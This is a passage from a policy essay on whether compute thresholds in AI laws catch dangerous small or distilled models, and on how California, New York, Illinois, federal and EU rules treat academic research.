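Open-weight models might seem a natural test of whether abilities reach small models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

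These figures measure how long the makers of closed models have an ability to themselves before anyone can download it, not how large the models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The lag matters a good deal for security, but it could be short even if every dangerous model were enormous.

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on such a card when compressed. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. So models exempt under these thresholds can apparently do much of what the most closely watched models could do a year earlier.

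Whether that is alarming depends on what last year's frontier models could do. A year's delay was enough to make small models safe when the best models were only mildly useful to an attacker, but it may not be enough now. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model six to seven months behind in Epoch's cybersecurity comparison, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so the defenders' head start didn't help in this case. The result is some evidence of what small models will be able to do in a year or so, if the pattern with consumer graphics cards continues, but not of what they can do today, since GLM-5.3 may well be a large model.

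Distillation is one way to transfer abilities from a large model (the teacher) to a smaller one (the student). The student's training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates 2 trillion tokens to train a student with 10 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests that the total should also include the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per teacher parameter, which adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still only about a sixth of the EU's threshold, although the teacher's training compute is well above it.

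How much of a dangerous ability survives distillation is an open question. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that distillation can produce powerful capabilities for a fraction of the compute, but they give no measurement. A student model could plausibly learn to write like its teacher without learning to plan a long cyberattack. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem and takes even less compute, typically under 1 per cent of that used in the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

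Extra computation at the time of use is another way around the threshold. A model that reasons at length before it answers, or produces many answers and picks the best, will solve harder problems without further training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26.

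One reply is that techniques that improve small models by using extra computation on each problem also help large models, possibly more, so small models are unlikely to overtake them. This is a good reason to expect the ranking to stay much the same, but a small model that becomes able to do something dangerous is still a risk even if a larger one can do it better. Cost is probably a more important limit, because the user has to pay for the extra computation on every problem. That should restrain petty criminals more than a well-funded group with one target.

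Adding computation at the time of use also eventually stops improving a model's results. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a GPT-4-level model running on 100,000 times the usual computation, most of which it might be unable to use. The paper also considers counting computation at the time of use toward the legal threshold, but finds serious problems with the idea. The total would depend partly on how people use the model, which a developer can't know before training.

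### Moving the line or replacing it

A regulator facing 200 covered models will be tempted to raise the threshold. This reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, because models between the old threshold and the new one are no longer covered. Heim and Koessler see two reasons for raising it. If tests have shown that models of a certain size pose little risk, exempting them sacrifices little safety, and the law would finally reflect that their risk is predictable. If the only reason is that more companies can now afford to train models above the threshold, the models are as risky as before, and the regulator is accepting more danger to reduce paperwork. The FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, would permit raising them for either reason.

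A regulator could instead divide the threshold by 2.5 every year, so that it kept pace with a given level of ability. California's threshold of 10^26 would fall to 6.4 × 10^24 in three years. Fewer dangerous models would fall below it, but Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that well over a hundred models would be covered, and their developers would increasingly be the start-ups and universities that the exemption was supposed to protect.

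Regulators could also set the threshold relative to the best current models. Heim and Koessler mention one that stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch's median forecast for 2030 puts 11 notable models above such a threshold, compared with more than 200 above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Hooker would rank models on an index of several risk measures, compare them with others of the same kind, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent each year. That would be 8 to 16 of the 162 notable models Epoch expects in 2030.

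A relative threshold, such as a percentile, keeps the number of regulated models manageable and limits over-inclusion, though it would cover some models even in a year when none was dangerous. Its larger fault is that it can miss dangerous models. GLM-5.3 could drop out of the top tier within months and still be able to attack Firefox. The threshold is also awkward for developers, who can't know where a model will rank until their competitors release theirs.

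Testing capability directly could reduce both errors, since it would exempt harmless large models from strict rules and catch dangerous small ones. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn are critical of compute thresholds but still want a bright line, because they think a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them. Bengio and colleagues warn that capability tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so some dangerous models would still pass.

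Requiring developers to test every model to qualify for the exemption would remove most of the relief it offers. To avoid this, a regulator could itself test a sample of popular open-weight models below the threshold. Anyone can download these models, so their developers would not have to file anything. But the regulator would find a dangerous model only after its release, when nobody can recall the copies.

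## What exemptions for academic research cover

University researchers mostly build small models or modify open-weight models that companies have released. A legislature can keep this work outside frontier rules by setting a threshold that academics are unlikely to reach, by exempting universities, or by exempting research, whoever does it. The choice matters most in unusual cases, such as a university that trains a very large model or a company that describes its work as research.

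### A threshold out of academics' reach

The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, has no academic exemption and relies on its threshold instead. Its duties apply to any "person", which includes any nongovernmental organisation. That covers a private university such as Stanford, though perhaps not a public one such as the University of California.

Neither was likely to train a covered model. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. With 1,000 of these chips, a university would have needed about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP:

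10^26 / (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds

The bill also proposed to give academics more computing power through CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute would have its own hardware and expert staff, and would be inside the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 members would plan it, but only after the legislature had provided money.

SB 53 revived CalCompute and set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the plan, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The consortium could not form without funding, and in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for it. In August, the state's register of agency reports listed no plan (State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*).

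A large allocation of free computing power from CalCompute could push a university over the threshold. SB 1047 would have valued that computing power at market prices, so the allocation would have counted in full. Under SB 53, the university might even be a large frontier developer, because the $500 million test includes gross revenue of any kind and the biggest private universities take in billions. Legislators presumably had technology companies in mind when they chose that figure.

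### New York's exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act explicitly exempts universities. The version the legislature passed in 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as "large developers" to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. The March 2026 amendments kept the exemption. New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited institutions in the state from the whole law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium through which New York universities share computing power, without mentioning research.

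The exemption depends on the institution and its purpose. Columbia would be exempt if it trained a frontier model for academic research, but probably not if it trained one to sell. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology would not be exempt in either case, because the exemption does not cover institutions in Massachusetts.

The exemption applies whatever the model's size or risk. A university training a model below 10^26 FLOP has no duties anyway, so the exemption matters only above that threshold, where the *Science* paper would give universities no relief. The exemption may be harmless while no university can afford to train such a model, but for the same reason it does academics little good.

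California's SB 53 has no equivalent exception for universities, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Illinois's SB 315 also has none in the version that the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The definitions in the FRONTIER Act's July 2026 text make no exception for universities either, but a university would reach that bill's upper tiers only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

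These provisions concern the development of frontier models, not a university's everyday use of AI. A federal draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, but UIDP, a group that promotes research partnerships between universities and companies, pointed out that universities using AI in admissions, hiring or financial aid could still have faced other rules.

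### Research as a purpose

The EU's AI Act exempts research regardless of who does it, including companies. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Neither exemption has a compute limit.

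Bengio and colleagues criticize early AI rules for leaving out high-risk areas, including systems still in research and development. They want auditors to have access from the start of development because a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before selling it. This helps explain why they ask for relief only for low-risk academic research, a much narrower exemption than the one in Article 2(8).

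American laws make narrower allowances for research. Under New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, a company does not "deploy" a model by sharing it with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. The Illinois senate's text adds "researching" to those purposes. A company can therefore let academics study an unreleased model without first publishing a release report. This exemption seems sensible because it makes outside scrutiny easier and leaves the developer's other duties in place.

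### Li's objection

A law that exempts academics could still harm their work if it discouraged companies from releasing the models they study. In an August article for *Fortune*, Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argued that SB 1047 would cripple academic research. Li wrote that computer science students learn from open-weight models, and that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse that nobody could fully predict. She also objected to requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on something that might be deleted.

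Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that they would cross it if public investment in AI caught up with private investment. That is true, and CalCompute was a step toward closing that gap. But the objection is weak under the *Science* paper's principle, because training a dangerous model at a university doesn't make it safer.

Bengio replied nine days later, in an article that Senator Wiener's office helped to place. He wrote that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception meant to let open-source developers comply (Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point in an open letter (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*).

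Li's reading was more reasonable than these replies suggest. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a 20 June amendment limited the duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but the same definition still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments added the missing words after Li's article appeared. Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that this gave open-weight models special treatment, since their developers would not have to shut down copies they did not control.

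The amendments on fine-tuning are a less complete answer. Under the 16 May version, someone could modify another developer's model without limit and never take over responsibility for it. Later versions transferred responsibility to anyone who did enough fine-tuning, and the final one added a minimum cost of $10 million. Wiener cited that figure as a response to the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

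That figure protects people who modify models, including nearly all academics, but not the developer that released the original. If a criminal spent $10,000 on fine-tuning, the developer could still have had to show that it took reasonable care. A higher threshold for fine-tuning leaves the original developer answerable for more modified versions, which gives it more reason to keep the model closed.

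The bill's supporters had two good replies: reasonable care does not mean preventing every misuse, and existing negligence law may already have exposed companies to similar claims. According to the sponsors' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a company could release any covered model openly if it tested the model and reasonably concluded that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities.

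Even so, Brookings accepts that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, because people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The law professor Mark Lemley thought compliance would still be a significant burden for open-source developers after the changes (Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*). Bengio wrote that compliance would not be a trivial box-checking exercise for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and he thought this right because nobody can take back a released model.

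The final text therefore answered Li's objection to the shutdown duty, but only partly answered the one about liability. The damage to academics would probably have been small at first. Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold, so Meta could have kept releasing it without any duties under the bill. Universities could have lost access to some larger models. The bill was intended to make companies withhold dangerous models, but fear of lawsuits might also have led them to withhold harmless ones, needlessly depriving academics of them. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can say how often either would have happened. The liability objection is much weaker against SB 53, because that law doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

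The two sides also disagreed about compliance costs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs" for start-ups training large models. Lemley said that start-ups would find it much harder than Google to set up compliance and monitoring systems. Neither gave a figure. A university below the threshold would have almost no direct cost, since it only has to multiply parameters by tokens to see that it is exempt. Above the threshold, the cost could be considerable. Under the Illinois senate's text, a private university with more than $500 million in revenue would have to pay for a yearly audit and a share of the state's costs of running the scheme.

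### Three hard cases

Suppose a university team downloads a frontier model with a trillion parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens. This takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25, so the team would have had no duties under that bill. The team also seems to be outside New York's law, even without the academic exemption, because a developer is a frontier developer under that law only if it has itself used enough computing power to pass the threshold (New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026)).

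The Illinois senate's text and the FRONTIER Act are less clear. Both define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model with computing power above the threshold, and both count computing power from the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. Read literally, this could make the team a frontier developer as soon as it starts work. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, but a cautious university lawyer might want written confirmation. In Europe, the AI Act doesn't cover the team while its version is used only for scientific research, but does once a hospital starts using it on patients.

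The amount of computing power the team uses is a poor measure of how dangerous its work is. Stripping out the model's safeguards and publishing the result takes little computing power but could do a lot of harm. This would not count as low-risk academic research under the *Science* paper's proposal, but New York's exemption doesn't require the research to be low-risk.

A university and a company that jointly train a model above the threshold would get less relief. SB 1047 would have covered them, since its definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". New York uses the same definition, which should stop the partners from escaping the law by each doing half the training. The university may be exempt for its academic research, but the company is not, and neither is the joint venture, because it is not an accredited university. The venture might still avoid the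 strictest duties. New York adds an affiliate's revenue to a developer's own only if one controls the other or both have the same controlling owner. If neither partner controls the venture, the company's revenue might not count.

The partners could also have the university train the model alone and then sell it to the company. New York's original law had a clause on developers that transfer all their rights in a model, but the amended definitions omit it. The university could claim the academic exemption, and the company could say it had not trained anything. The state's best answer would be that training a model to sell it is not academic research.

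A company in the United States would gain little by calling its unreleased model research. Several of SB 1047's duties began before training, and the developer had to assess the model before using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, such as writing the company's code. New York's academic exemption does not cover companies, although they do not have to publish a release report until they deploy the model. The Illinois senate's text requires large frontier developers to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months.

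The research label could matter more in Europe because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. But under the Act, supplying a system for the developer's own use also counts as putting it into service, so a company that relied on the model in its daily business could lose the exclusion. An AI company's daily business includes AI research, so a model that helps to build its successor could plausibly be either excluded or covered.
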